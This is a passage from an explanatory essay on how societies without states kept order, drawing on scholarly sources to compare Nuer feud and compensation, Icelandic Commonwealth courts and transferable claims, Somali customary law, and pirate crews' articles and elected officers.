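| **Different groups of villages** | An effort to settle, but some long feuds and a growing number of unsettled deaths |
| **Different large sections of a tribe** | General agreement that the killer's side ought to pay, but often no payment; the victim's kin waited for the next big fight |
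| **Different tribes** | No compensation, and a state of war if one side sought revenge |

According to Evans-Pritchard, people paid compensation mainly because they feared that the injured man and his kin would use force, and this fear faded when the kin lived far away. Sometimes the system broke down even within a tribe. Two large sections of the Gaajok tribe apparently killed so many of each other's members that they gave up on compensation.

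Distance also changed who joined in. The Nuer had what anthropologists call segmentary lineages. Each branch of the family tree acted as a political group, divided into smaller branches, and united with its neighbours against more distant relatives. In the Lou tribe, two groups of villages, the Leng and the Nyarkwac, had a long feud. When the Nyarkwac quarrelled over water with a larger section, the Rumjok, the Leng were supposed to side with their old enemies, the Nyarkwac. All three belonged to one half of the tribe and would unite if the other half attacked. If another tribe attacked, the two halves were supposed to fight together.

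An alliance of this kind can deter a strong group from attacking a weak one. Some Nuer said that others stayed out of a fight between well-matched sections, and that relatives came to help only if one side was too weak to manage alone. A stronger attacker therefore could not count on facing only his victim's village. But the same rule could turn a quarrel over a water hole into a battle between large parts of a tribe. The truce between former enemies lasted only as long as the bigger fight, so it did not resolve their own feud.

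People did not always side with their nearest relatives on the family tree. In *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars*, the historian Douglas Johnson shows that some Nuer groups in two river valleys developed closer relations through kinship with neighbouring Dinka than with distant Nuer. This supports Gluckman's view of how marriage and residence shape loyalties, but it makes the rule about uniting against outsiders less reliable.

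Some people had little protection from either kin or alliances. A man from a weak lineage might be clearly in the right and still get nothing, because his family could not frighten the other side. Nuer who would not steal a fellow tribesman's cow without some claim to it saw nothing wrong with taking one from another tribe, and they also raided the Dinka for cattle. Nuer tribes were not supposed to kill women and children when they fought each other, but Gluckman notes that this rule did not cover raids on foreigners.

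### Testing the theory across Africa

If a man's relatives must join his fights, this obligation may turn small disputes into large ones more often than it deters people from fighting. Moscona, Nunn and Robinson tested this with data on recent violence in *Segmentary Lineage Organization and Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2020). They classified an ethnic group as having segmentary lineages if its members traced descent through a single line, male or female, and knew how the branches were related; the branches had political and administrative roles; and close relatives tended to live near each other. They classified groups that failed any of these conditions as lacking segmentary lineages.

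The information came mainly from ethnographies of the 1940s to 1970s. The economists excluded groups with incomplete evidence, leaving 74 with segmentary lineages, including the Nuer, and 71 without. They counted violent events on each group's traditional land from 1997 to 2014. Groups with segmentary lineages had 104 to 116% more deadly incidents, depending on which other differences between groups the analysis took into account. They also had more deaths and more months of fighting.

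Groups with segmentary lineages might be more violent for some unrelated reason, such as their history or their distance from the state. Moscona and colleagues therefore studied 68 pairs of neighbouring groups in which only one had segmentary lineages. They divided the land into ten-kilometre squares and compared those close to the border. Climate, history and the reach of the state should change gradually across such a border, so a sudden jump in violence would suggest that the lineages were the cause. Surveys confirmed that the ethnic identity people reported did change abruptly there.

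Violence was also higher on the segmentary side of the border, but only by 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how much something typically varies), compared with 0.33 to 0.62 when the economists compared whole groups. They suggest that fighting spills across the border and narrows the gap. Another of their tests casts some doubt on this, because it found no more conflict among groups with segmentary neighbours, though it might miss a spillover close to the border. The two sets of figures are also hard to compare, because conflict varies differently among small squares, most of which had none, than among whole ethnic territories. The border results make it more likely that the lineages have some effect of their own, but they give less reason to think this effect is very large.

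The pattern of conflict fits the idea that quarrels escalate. The difference between groups with segmentary lineages and those without was greater for retaliatory conflicts than for others, and it grew with the number of deaths. Conflicts lasted longer among the segmentary groups, but there was no consistent evidence that new ones started more often. Unusually dry months brought more violence to these groups and had no clear effect on the rest, as one would expect if lineages turn small disputes over scarce resources into bigger ones.

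### Does this refute the peace in the feud?

These results suggest that the fear of feuds does not make a society peaceful overall. If the risk of a fight spreading made people much less willing to start one, new conflicts should be rarer where lineages are strongest, and they were not.

However, Moscona and colleagues did not compare societies with feuds to societies without them. Their 71 other groups included former kingdoms, peoples organised around village chiefs and peoples organised by age, and some of these may have feuded too. Their data also do not record which groups still had mediators or paid compensation. All the groups lived under modern states, and some of the violence was between governments and rebels rather than between families who could negotiate in a chief's homestead.

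The economists usually had to link violence to a group by where it happened, because descriptions of the incidents rarely gave the fighters' ethnicity. They could match only 9.1% of conflicts by participant, but the results for these were similar.

More conflict is also not always worse for the people involved. In the eastern Congo, the Rega people used their lineages to raise a self-defence force, the Raia Mutomboki, against the FDLR, an armed group. Moscona and colleagues give this as an example of how segmentary lineages mobilise fighters. Each battle adds to the count of incidents, but the count does not measure what would have happened to the villagers if they had been unable to fight back.

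A more modest version of the peace-keeping claim is that feud restrains violence within a segment but widens it between segments, which is roughly what Evans-Pritchard described. Groups with segmentary lineages also had more local conflicts in which both sides probably came from the same village or ethnic group. This finding counts against the idea that lineages keep a people at peace with itself and turn its violence on foreigners. It need not contradict the more modest claim, because an ethnic group is far larger than a segment. A battle between the Leng and the Nyarkwac, or a war between two Nuer tribes, would count as a conflict within the Nuer.

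To test the modest version, researchers would need to sort killings by how closely the two sides were related and how near they lived, and find out how many ended in compensation. Without such figures, the evidence that feud restrains close neighbours is mostly ethnography, including much that Nuer told Evans-Pritchard about events he did not see. The evidence that lineage loyalties enlarge quarrels is stronger, because his account and the modern data agree on it.

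## How does a legal system work when victims must enforce the judgments?

Unlike the Nuer, medieval Icelanders who wanted compensation for a killing could go to court. From about 930 to 1262, the society historians call the Icelandic Commonwealth had detailed laws, a yearly national assembly and several levels of court, but no king, army or police. When a court found a man guilty, the person who had brought the case had to carry out the sentence.

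The laws of the Icelandic Commonwealth survive in collections called *Grágás*, in manuscripts from about 1260 to 1280, when Norwegian rule was beginning. Gogłoza (2020), in *Adjudication of Disputes in the Icelandic Commonwealth*, warns that the scribes may have included rules they hoped the new king would adopt. The sagas, long prose narratives, describe many lawsuits, but the stories are often set two or three centuries before they were written. Sagas about the late twelfth and thirteenth centuries were written closer to the events, though by then the courts were losing authority.

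### Chieftains, courts and one official

In the early twelfth century Iceland had no towns, and its roughly 60,000 people lived on scattered farms. Every farmer with his own household had to attach himself to a chieftain. The two men formed this bond by declaring it publicly before witnesses, and either could end it in a similar way. A farmer could choose any chieftain in his quarter of the country, so neighbours might follow rival chieftains. He supported his chieftain in political struggles in return for help in disputes.

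A chieftaincy was private property that its owner could sell, share, give away or leave to his heirs. It carried a seat on the council that made the laws and the right to appoint judges. A chieftaincy was worth little without followers, and a chieftain who lost too many might have to sell. According to *Grágás*, there were 39 chieftaincies, plus nine lesser ones to balance the quarters' votes on the council.

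The only public official was the law-speaker, who served for three years. He recited a third of the laws each summer and told anyone who asked what the law was, but he could not order anyone to obey it.

*Discovering Law*, by Kerekes and Williamson, describes a court system in which thirteen local assemblies met each spring to judge lesser cases. More serious cases went to the Althing, a national assembly that met for two weeks in June. Each quarter of the country had its own court there, with 36 judges who were ordinary farmers. At least 31 of them had to agree. If they could not, the case went to the Fifth Court, a court of appeal that decided by simple majority.

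### From an injury to outlawry

Under the procedure Gogłoza reconstructs from *Grágás*, a man wounded in a quarrel must report the attack before the third sunrise to the five nearest householders who were not involved. He and any companions who were with him during the attack may take revenge until the next Althing, but anyone else has only 24 hours to avenge him. If the victim dies, the killer has twelve hours to confess at the first house where he is safe from the dead man's relatives. A killer who fails to do so is legally a murderer and cannot plead self-defence.

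To sue, a victim goes to the attacker's home, or as near as he safely can, and summons him in front of two witnesses. For a case at the Althing, he must do this at least a month in advance. He has to name the correct penalty himself, because the law fixes it and the judges decide only whether the accused is guilty. At the Althing, he repeats the charge in public and draws lots with other litigants for a place in the queue.

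His witnesses repeat the formal words he spoke when he named them, rather than giving their own accounts of what happened, and if they leave out anything important they are guilty of false testimony. Where nobody can testify in this way, a panel of neighbours says whether it believes the charge. The panel has five members if the penalty is a fine and nine if it is outlawry. The defendant can then ask five neighbours to confirm facts in his favour.

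The fines were 3, 6 or 12 marks. More serious offences led to outlawry, which removed a person's legal protection, so others could attack him without owing anything. Defying a judgment could also lead to outlawry. A lesser outlaw had to leave Iceland for three years, and if he stayed he became a full outlaw. Anyone could kill a full outlaw, and nobody was allowed to shelter him or help him leave the country. According to *Laws of Early Iceland, Grágás*, a translation of the law code, his captors had to kill him within a bowshot of where they caught him and cover the corpse.

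Outlawry made it safer to punish someone and riskier to help him. Before the sentence, a victim who killed his attacker could expect a claim from the dead man's family. Afterwards, the family had no claim, and friends who hid the outlaw could be prosecuted. The prosecutor also took half of the outlaw's property, after the outlaw's wife had received her share, and the community took the rest, according to *Fjorn's Notes on Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (Dunn, 2016), a summary of the historian William Ian Miller's standard study of Icelandic feud, *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990). Outlaws could win their own freedom by killing other outlaws.

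This system worked poorly against a man with enough armed friends to ignore the sentence. Sigurðsson's *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* describes a quarrel that began around 1157, when the chieftain Einarr Þorgilsson accused another chieftain of fathering his sister's child. The accused man proved his innocence by carrying a hot iron, and the bishop fined Einarr, who did not pay. Einarr later discovered that the accusation had been true and that a third chieftain, Hvamm-Sturla, had helped to hide it. He took Sturla to court for this, and Sturla sued him over the unpaid fine. Both won, and both were sentenced to three years' exile.

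They enforced these judgments by seizing each other's property. The next summer Einarr, who was still in Iceland, looted and burned Sturla's farm on his way to the Althing. The feud went on until Sturla defeated him in battle in 1171. The following year the two most powerful chieftains in the country gave a verdict that both men accepted.

### Settling out of court

That verdict came from arbitration, which Sigurðsson considers the most important way of settling disputes in the Commonwealth. The two sides first shook hands on a promise to accept the result. The arbitrators then compared the injuries on each side and usually ordered one party to pay the difference. They could not outlaw anyone or take away his land or chieftaincy unless the parties had allowed it beforehand. Chieftains helped decide about three-quarters of the arbitrated cases Sigurðsson studied.

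Arbitrators did not need an executive because they chose terms that both sides could accept without dishonour. But what the parties would accept depended partly on their strength. Around 1180 the wife of a chieftain named Páll Sölvason tried to gouge out one of Hvamm-Sturla's eyes and wounded his face. Páll let Sturla set his own compensation, a gesture of respect that called for moderation in return. Sturla asked for the value of 240 cows. Páll refused to pay and went to Jón Loptsson, the most powerful chieftain in Iceland, who got the sum reduced to the value of 30 cows. To make the reduction easier for Sturla to accept, Loptsson gave him gifts and fostered his son Snorri.

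The settlement kept the peace, but the compensation for the injury fell by seven-eighths because Páll had found a powerful friend. Byock (2024) writes in *Viking Age Iceland* that an arbitrator's supporters usually wanted a compromise that "did not seriously disturb the existing balance of power". Icelanders could find this honourable. Byock retells a story in which a man named Ketil persuades a chieftain to accept arbitration by describing how he had once given up his own demand for full justice.

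### Selling a claim to someone stronger

A poor farmer had no powerful ally like Loptsson and could not frighten anyone into paying, but he could transfer his claim to someone who could. They made the agreement before at least two witnesses, and the new owner took over the case as if he were the victim. He might keep the compensation as his fee, or ask the victim for help in a later dispute. If he failed to prosecute the claim through his own fault, he risked lesser outlawry.

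Friedman made this practice famous in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979). He wrote that Iceland's institutions "might almost have been invented by a mad economist" to see how far markets could replace government. A victim too weak to collect compensation can sell the claim to someone strong enough to collect it, so an attacker gains little by choosing weak victims. Competition should also protect the poor, because a chieftain who neglects his followers will lose them. Friedman estimated that even in the Commonwealth's most violent period, the rate of killing was about the same as in the modern United States.

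An invented example shows how transferring a claim could deter an attacker. Suppose a victim is owed 12 marks but has only a 10% chance of collecting them, so his claim is worth 1.2 marks to him. A chieftain has an 80% chance of collecting and would spend 3 marks on the case, so the claim is worth 6.6 marks to him. Both gain if the chieftain buys the claim at any price between 1.2 and 6.6 marks. The sale raises the attacker's expected loss from 1.2 marks to 9.6.

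The attacker's expected loss is the same whatever the chieftain pays for the claim. This matters because Miller's main objection concerns the price. Gogłoza, drawing on Miller, reports that the stronger party almost always dictated the terms in the sagas, and that some people used violence to make victims hand over their claims. A victim who receives 1.3 marks has made a poor bargain, but his attacker still faces a powerful enemy. Gogłoza accepts that transfers left virtually no Icelander completely defenceless.

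Bad terms could still weaken deterrence. A victim who expects to gain nothing has little reason to report an attack before the third sunrise, and without a report there may be no claim to buy. The attacker may also have a chieftain. If this cuts the buyer's chance of success to one in two and raises his costs to 6 marks, the claim is worth nothing to him. He might take it anyway to gain prestige or hurt a rival, but the victim's protection then depends on the chieftains' politics. Sigurðsson says that chieftains supported their followers with little regard for who was in the right, since refusing one would worry the others. An attacker could therefore count on his chieftain's support just as a victim could.

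### Who could choose a protector?

Gogłoza (2018), in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, argues that admirers of the Icelandic Commonwealth mistake a minority's privileges for universal rights. An early twelfth-century chronicle records 4,560 farmers with full political rights, less than 8% of the population. Most other people belonged to a farmer's household, worked largely for food and lodging, and followed whichever chieftain the farmer chose. They could change households only during a few days each May.

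Some of these people were protected, because the head of a household had reasons to defend it. But a servant whose own master beat him could hardly rely on the master's chieftain. Widows and single women over twenty kept control of their claims for assault and minor injuries, though a man had to represent them in court. Other women had to transfer their claims. People who could work but belonged to no household were worst off among the free, because others could drive them away, castrate them or even kill them without owing anything.

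Slavery lasted until about the middle of the eleventh century, and debt bondage lasted as long as the Commonwealth did. Gogłoza describes owners' power over slaves as absolute. The code provided for a case against a chieftain who killed his own slave, but left the matter to the other chieftains of his assembly.

Independent farmers were not equally free either. A tenant who left his landlord's following might lose his farm, and sometimes the livestock he rented with it. Historians disagree about how many farmers were in this position. The archaeologist Orri Vésteinsson believes that there were about 2,500 leased farms in the twelfth century and that their tenants were free only in a technical sense. Sigurðsson estimates, as Gogłoza also reports, that tenants made up no more than a quarter of farmers even in the thirteenth century, and that they were fairly independent. Competition among chieftains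 protected perhaps half of the farmers on Vésteinsson's figures and most of them on Sigurðsson's, though still a minority of Icelanders.

The level of violence does not show how well the poor were protected. *Violence in Medieval Iceland* argues that the country was less violent than the sagas imply, and that long feuds mostly involved chieftains and wealthy farmers, who could afford them. Disputes between rich and poor were less bloody. This could mean that transferable claims deterred the rich from attacking the poor, or that the poor usually gave in, since a tenant who let his landlord take a disputed meadow would not appear in any count of killings.

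### How the chieftaincies fell into a few hands

The right to change chieftains is useful only while there are several to choose from. Antonsson recounts in *History* that a handful of families owned most of the chieftaincies by the early thirteenth century. By the late 1250s three men held all the chieftaincies, and all three had obligations to the king of Norway.

Fighting increased as the chieftains' territories grew. Byock, whom Kerekes and Williamson quote, finds almost no pitched battles in Iceland's first three centuries. In the Sturlung age, which lasted from about 1220 to 1264 and is named after Hvamm-Sturla's descendants, chieftains fought first for regional power and then for the whole country. In 1241, men apparently acting for the king killed Loptsson's foster son Snorri, by then a famous writer and politician.

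In agreements of 1262 to 1264 the Icelanders became taxpaying subjects of the king of Norway, who guaranteed trade and transport between the two countries. New law codes soon gave royal officials sole power to prosecute offenders and carry out sentences, and banned feuds and almost all private lawsuits. Disputes among the elite still sometimes led to bloodshed in the fourteenth century. The old ruling families benefited from the change. In 1302 the Icelanders said they would renew the agreement only if royal offices went to men from families that had once held chieftaincies.

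Defenders of the Commonwealth often blame its collapse on the tithe, a property tax that Iceland adopted in 1096 or 1097. Half of it went to the owners of local churches, many of them chieftains, to pay for the priest and the building. A farmer could leave a chieftain who served him badly, but he could not stop paying tithes to the chieftain's church. Kerekes and Williamson therefore argue that the tithe undermined the old institutions, which did not fail on their own.

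Antonsson accepts that the tithe helped leading men to extend their power, but doubts that it was the main cause, because the churches were also expensive to run. The number of chieftaincies may also have started to fall before the tithe was introduced. Sigurðsson estimates that there were 50 to 60 until the middle of the eleventh century and fewer from then on. This estimate relies on sagas that another historian, Gunnar Karlsson, does not trust for the purpose. Karlsson thinks the number stayed between 36 and 39 for most of the period.

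The historian Sverrir Jakobsson gives more weight to a 1190 decree by the Norwegian archbishop that forbade chieftains to hold church office while pursuing worldly affairs. Leading families had to choose, and those that chose politics pursued it more single-mindedly. They also began to justify their growing power by the idea that a Christian ruler had a duty to keep the peace. This helps explain why they wanted to rule territories rather than merely win lawsuits, but not how some families had already become powerful enough to try.

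The king became involved later still, from about 1218, when leading chieftains began to become his retainers in return for titles and status. By the 1250s he was in effect granting them their territories. With royal support available, the chieftains had more to win or lose in their rivalry. But the king mostly worked through men who already controlled large regions, and for decades their quarrels and farmers' resistance kept him from gaining control of the whole country.

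All these explanations are compatible with a weakness in the institutions themselves. A chieftain who won cases attracted followers, and more followers helped him win the next case. He could also buy or inherit additional chieftaincies, and nobody had the power to stop him. The tithe, the Church and the king probably sped up this concentration of power, but the system relied on competition between chieftains and had no way to preserve it. A sentence of outlawry worked only if the man's neighbours dared to enforce it, and few farmers would have dared to act against the lord of an entire region. Still, the Commonwealth lasted more than three centuries, so the weakness took a long time to destroy it.

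### Xeer, the customary law of the Somalis

Somali customary law, or *xeer*, also depends on the parties to enforce its judgments. The anthropologist I. M. Lewis described how it worked among herders in northern Somalia in *A Pastoral Democracy* (1961). Every man belonged to a group of a few hundred to a few thousand men, related through the male line, who had agreed to pay and receive compensation together. The usual compensation for killing a man was 100 camels.

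Sharing compensation within a group works like insurance. If 1,000 men share the payment for a killing equally, each owes a tenth of a camel, whereas paying all 100 camels alone would have ruined the killer. The victim's relatives are more likely to get paid, and the killer's relatives have a reason to control him, as under the group liability of the Nuer. When groups quarrel, elders meet, hear both sides and decide what one group owes the other, but they rely on each group to collect from its own members. If a group refuses to pay, the other side can threaten revenge.

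An Icelander with few relatives could transfer his claim to an unrelated chieftain. A Somali's protection depends much more on the size and strength of his own group. Members of small clans have sometimes become clients of larger ones, but this leaves them dependent on their patrons. Joakim Gundel's *The Predicament of the 'Oday'* (2006), a study of Somali elders, describes how minorities struggle to get compensation from strong clans that do not fear them.

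Women depend on male relatives to bring their cases, and elders have traditionally set the compensation for killing a woman at 50 camels, half the rate for a man. Gundel also describes families settling a rape by marrying the victim to her attacker. Such a marriage can prevent a feud between two groups of men, but it harms the woman.

Xeer now operates alongside state courts and those of al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that controls much of the south. The political scientist Vanda Felbab-Brown, who did interviews in Somalia for *The Hard, Hot, Dusty Road to Accountability, Reconciliation, and Peace in Somalia* (2018), found that even people from government-held areas took disputes to al-Shabaab. They considered its courts quicker and less corrupt than the state's and expected it to enforce the rulings. Enforcement especially appeals to people from weak clans, whose opponents might ignore an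 elders' judgment. The International Crisis Group reported in *Women and Al-Shabaab's Insurgency* (2019) that some women also got better results from al-Shabaab's courts in divorce and inheritance cases than they could expect under clan custom.

Al-Shabaab's courts attract litigants because they offer weak claimants an enforcer whom the other side fears, which xeer (Somali customary law) cannot promise. People's use of the courts is not good evidence that they support al-Shabaab, since a defendant may appear only because he is afraid to refuse. The group also extorts money from the population and punishes some offences with amputation or death.

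## How did pirate crews keep order on board?

Pirates had no courts, whereas Iceland had courts that a powerful man could ignore if he had enough armed friends. Pirates were also all armed and spent weeks at sea together, yet they seem to have robbed and fought one another fairly rarely. The economist Peter Leeson argues in *An-arrgh-chy* (2007) that they managed this with self-enforcing rules, many of which were meant to control their own officers.

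A crew had the same problem as a farmer who hires a guard. It needed a captain whose orders nobody would dispute in a chase or a battle, but a captain with that much power could also keep the best food, cheat on the division of loot and beat anyone who complained.

### Why merchant captains were autocrats

Many pirates knew this problem from experience. The historian Marcus Rediker (1981), in *Under the Banner of King Death*, identified the previous occupations of 157 pirates active between 1716 and 1726 and found that 144 had served on merchant ships. Such a ship typically belonged to a dozen or so merchants who stayed on land. It could be away for nine months or more, and the owners could not see whether the sailors were neglecting the ship, stealing cargo or planning to take both. They therefore put a captain in charge of food, pay, work and punishment, and often gave him a small share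 in the ship or chose an owner's relative. The law let him beat disobedient sailors and dock their wages. A 200-ton ship carried only 13 to 17 men, so he could watch them all.

In Leeson's view, merchant ship owners could not have let sailors elect their captain, because the sailors would have chosen somebody lenient. But sailors had little protection from a bad captain. Some captains cut rations, withheld pay dishonestly or used beatings to settle personal scores. Sailors could sue and sometimes won, but it was often one man's word against another's. Mutiny was dangerous, because a man who rebelled was at the captain's mercy if his shipmates lost their nerve. Records survive of fewer than 60 mutinies on English and American merchant ships between 1700 and 1750, and only half succeeded.

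Pirates stole their ships, so they had no absent owners to satisfy. The crew owned the ship jointly and could choose whichever captain suited them.

### Two elected officers and a written agreement

Pirate crews usually elected their captain and could remove him by majority vote. Rediker quotes a contemporary description of the captain's authority as absolute "in fighting, chasing, or being chased". A council, which usually included every man on the ship, made the final decision on other important matters. Charles Vane's crew voted him out for cowardice. Christopher Moody's crew forced him and twelve of his supporters into an open boat, and nobody heard of them again.

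The crew gave most of a merchant captain's other powers to a quartermaster, whom it also elected. He handed out food, divided the loot, settled quarrels and punished minor offences. Leeson quotes William Snelgrave, an English slave trader whom pirates captured off Sierra Leone in 1719, on how seriously crews took this division of power. Some pirate captains borrowed fine clothes from the loot to impress the women on shore, without asking the quartermaster. Snelgrave wrote that the crews were furious and said that if they allowed this, the captains would soon take whatever they liked.

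A quartermaster could cheat too, as Samuel Burgess did when dividing food in 1691, and his crew marooned him on a remote shore. Crews also limited the quartermaster's discretion by writing down their rules, called articles, before a voyage. Every man swore to follow them, and one crew swore over a hatchet because nobody had a Bible. If the crew disagreed about what an article meant, it appointed a jury to decide.

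The best-known articles are those of Bartholomew Roberts, who at one point commanded four ships and 508 men. They appear in *A General History of the Pyrates*, first published in 1724 under the name of Captain Charles Johnson. The table lists most of the articles.

| Subject | Rule on Roberts's ship |
|---|---|
| **Decisions** | Every man has a vote on important matters |
| **Food and drink** | Everyone has an equal right to fresh food and strong drink, unless the crew votes to ration them |
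| **Loot** | Two shares each for the captain and quartermaster, one and a half for the master, boatswain and gunner, one and a quarter for other officers, and one for everyone else |
| **Injuries** | 800 dollars from the common stock for losing a limb, and less for smaller injuries |
| **Stealing from the company** | Marooning, if the theft is worth a dollar or more |
| **Stealing from a crewmate** | The crew slits the thief's ears and nose and puts him ashore in an inhabited place |
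| **Quarrels** | No blows on board; the two men fight on shore with sword and pistol |
| **Weapons** | Each man keeps his gun, pistols and cutlass clean and ready |
| **Desertion** | Death or marooning for leaving the ship, or one's post in battle |
| **Breaking up** | Nobody may suggest it until each man has made £1,000 |

The articles also banned gambling for money, required anyone drinking after eight in the evening to do so on the open deck, and gave musicians Sundays off.

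### Why the crew could enforce the rules

Rediker found crew-size estimates for 37 pirate ships, which averaged just under 80 men. Some crews were much larger, such as Blackbeard's crew of about 300 on the *Queen Anne's Revenge*. Unlike a merchant captain, whom the law backed even when he mistreated his sailors, a pirate captain had no outside support against some 80 armed men. The articles told the crew to keep their weapons ready for battle, and they could use the same weapons against him. Hobbes's point that the weak can kill the strong applied especially well here, since pirate captains often had no cabin to themselves.

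Voting also removed much of the danger of mutiny. Pirates could see from a vote how many men opposed the captain before anyone drew a weapon, while a merchant sailor could not be sure who would join him until he had already rebelled.

A captain received two shares to an ordinary man's one, so he had little money to buy followers, and rivals had little reason to kill for his job. These small differences in pay depended partly on who owned the ship. The buccaneers, who raided Spanish America in the seventeenth century with or without a government's permission, had similar agreements. But Alexander Exquemelin, a surgeon who sailed with them, wrote that the captain drew two shares for himself and another four or five, or more, for the use of his ship.

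Sharing the loot was not enough to keep the men honest. Suppose a crew of 80 has about 84 shares in all, and a man with one share hides £100 of loot. If he had handed it in, his share of it would have been a little over £1, so hiding it leaves him almost £99 better off. This temptation helps to explain the harsh penalties. Theft from the common stock also robbed the whole crew, so every man had a direct reason to punish it. Under Roberts's articles, the penalty was somewhat lighter for theft from a single crewmate, which cost the others nothing.

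A thief had few places to hide anything on a crowded pirate ship. Rediker calculates that pirate ships had about 3 tons of capacity per man, while large merchant ships at three colonial ports had between 8.6 and 12. Some crews also searched one another at random. Marooning could deter even men who cared little about the distant future, as the loss of future trade could not, because a marooned man could starve within weeks. It was also easier to carry out than outlawry in Iceland, since the crew only had to sail away and did not need to hunt anyone down.

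A man who disliked a crew's articles could look for another crew before signing. A crew that disagreed could split, with one group drawing up new articles and leaving in a captured ship. Rediker thinks these splits made pirate society chronically unstable but also spread its customs. More than 70% of the pirates active between 1716 and 1726 belonged to crews connected by such splits, joint voyages or shared members. But a pirate could not leave whenever he wanted. Roberts's men risked death for deserting and were not supposed to talk about disbanding until they were rich.

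### How good is the evidence?

Much of this account relies on Captain Johnson's book, and nobody knows for certain who he was. Scholars long believed he was the novelist Daniel Defoe, whose name gave the book some of its authority, but many historians now reject this. Brooks Historical's *"Capt. Charles Johnson" was indeed Nathaniel Mist* (2021) argues that he was the London newspaper publisher Nathaniel Mist, and cites the historian Arne Bialuschewski's evidence that Mist's foreman registered the book for him in June 1724. The registration is good evidence that Mist owned the rights, but weaker evidence that he wrote the book.

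The author, whose identity is uncertain, mixed fact with invention. His book describes a pirate colony called Libertalia that historians regard as a fable, and its story of a minor pirate named John Gow changed substantially between the 1725 and 1728 editions. Leeson acknowledges the errors but notes that specialists still treat the book as a major source.

Sources other than Captain Johnson also describe the main institutions. Snelgrave spent a month among about 240 pirates and described the elected captain and the quartermaster who could overrule him. Exquemelin recorded buccaneer agreements decades earlier. The pirate Walter Kennedy testified at his trial that crews divided power because they had suffered under cruel officers, though he faced hanging and had an obvious reason to blame them. The exact wording of Roberts's articles is less certain than the general practice. The articles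 do not mention electing or removing a captain, so the evidence for that comes from descriptions of what crews did.

The claim that the rules worked well is harder to support. Leeson points out that reports of abusive quartermasters are rare, but pirates left few records of their own, and a man cheated or marooned by his shipmates was unlikely to leave any. Commonplace's *Capitalists of the Caribbean*, a review of the book in which Leeson later expanded his argument, criticizes him for relying on a handful of published sources and reading them with his conclusion already in mind. The criticism is partly fair here, because he treats the lack of reported abuse as a sign of good government.

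Leeson says that the articles required unanimous consent, but this covered only the people whom the crew asked. Rediker finds that most pirates were volunteers from captured ships, and that crews occasionally forced men to join, usually because they had useful skills. Leeson says that some forced men had to sign the articles, while others did not have to but could not vote until they did. The number of forced men is hard to determine because a captured pirate could save his life by claiming that he had been forced, and some volunteers asked their new shipmates to pretend to force them for this reason.

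Black sailors may not all have had a say either. They made up between 13% and 98% of each of the 23 crews for which figures exist. According to Commonplace, Leeson's book shows that some black sailors had full rights on board, but it is unclear whether the rest did.

### Did pirates invent their rules or bring them along?

Leeson argues that pirates' rules were efficient because they suited the work, and were not just the best outlaws could manage. His main evidence comes from privateers, private warships that governments licensed to attack enemy merchant ships. Privateers could use the courts, but like pirates they had large crews, paid them in shares and wrote articles. One expedition of 1708 to 1711 promised twenty pieces of eight to the first man to sight a valuable prize. Since privateers chose these rules when they had other options, the lack of a court cannot be the whole reason pirates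 used them.

Pirates may have copied what they already knew, which is a simpler explanation that fits the same evidence. In *'Piratical Schemes and Contracts'* (2013), Fox argues from the pirates' articles that they took nearly all their social practices from lawful life on land and at sea. Fox also thinks they were less democratic and less equal than their reputation suggests, and that they wanted to rise within the existing social order rather than overturn it. Fox and Leeson could both be right about shares and injury payments, since sailors might have brought these customs with them and kept them because they worked.

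The election of captains is harder to explain as a borrowed custom, because merchant owners, the navy and the backers of privateers all appointed theirs. Leeson's explanation, that pirates could elect a captain because they had no absent owners, is most convincing on this point. It also fits the case of William Kidd, a privateer turned pirate whose ship had investors on land. A contemporary found him strangely unlike other pirate captains because he was always calling for his pistols and threatening to knock out the brains of anyone who contradicted him.

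Leeson also compares five voyages of exploration and finds more harmony under the relatively democratic leadership of Roald Amundsen and Ernest Shackleton than under Ferdinand Magellan, James Cook and Robert Scott. The comparison adds little, because the voyages span four centuries and Shackleton did not let his men elect any officers.

### What it meant for everyone else

Pirates kept order among themselves so that they could rob other people more effectively. Unlike mafias, they did not claim to protect anyone outside the group. Their rules about clean weapons, desertion and rewards for spotting a prize made them more dangerous. Under the insurance scheme of Exquemelin's buccaneers, a man who lost his right arm received either 600 pieces of eight or six slaves.

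The pirates who captured Captain Snelgrave applied their idea of justice to sailors but not to enslaved people. Pirates often asked captured sailors how their captain had treated them, and whipped or killed captains who had been cruel. When Snelgrave's men spoke well of him, the pirates offered to reward him by seizing a Portuguese slave ship, selling the people on board and giving him the money. He declined because he feared being charged with complicity.

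Captains who hid valuables risked torture, and one pirate, Philip Lyne, confessed to killing 37 ships' masters, though Rediker stresses that this was exceptional.

Pirates protected each other somewhat as kin do in a feud. English-speaking crews consistently refused to attack one another, and they took revenge on whole colonies for executing pirates. Blackbeard burned a ship because it came from Boston, where the authorities had hanged pirates. In 1724 the lieutenant governor of Bermuda reported that residents were reluctant to give evidence against pirates because they feared reprisals against the island's ships.

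But governments had far more men and money, and the crews never found a reliable way to replace their losses or combine their strength. Rediker estimates there were around 2,000 English-speaking pirates at any one time between 1716 and 1718, and fewer than 200 by 1726. About 5,000 men took part over the decade. Governments executed at least 400 of them and probably 500 to 600, or roughly one in ten.

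The navy was only partly responsible for this. *Pirates, Merchants, and Imperial Authority in the British Atlantic, 1716-1726* (Wilson 2017) describes the navy's greatest victory, in 1722, when Captain Chaloner Ogle defeated Roberts off the African coast. Roberts died, and the authorities hanged 52 of his men. This was the only measurable success against pirates that year, even though the navy had an average of 24 ships in the regions where they operated. An anonymous writer complained in 1724 that pirates had "Risen up like Mushrooms" despite the warships' presence.

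Wilson gives more weight than earlier historians did to measures that caught few pirates but made their lives harder, including new laws, armed ships that colonists paid for and patrols that merchants had demanded. Pirates also depended on traders ashore to buy their loot and sell them supplies. Bialuschewski, whose work Wilson discusses, concludes that piracy declined because pirates lost access to colonial markets.

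## Does a mafia sell protection or extort it?

Unlike pirates, who robbed strangers and sailed away, a mafioso lives among the people who pay him, and he usually tells them that he is keeping somebody else from robbing them. The best-known theory of the mafia, by the sociologist Diego Gambetta (1993), starts from the cases in which this is true. *Sicilian Mafia* treats the mafia as an industry that produces, promotes and sells private protection. Gambetta relied heavily on the confessions of eight mafiosi and the trials that followed.

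### A guarantee on a horse

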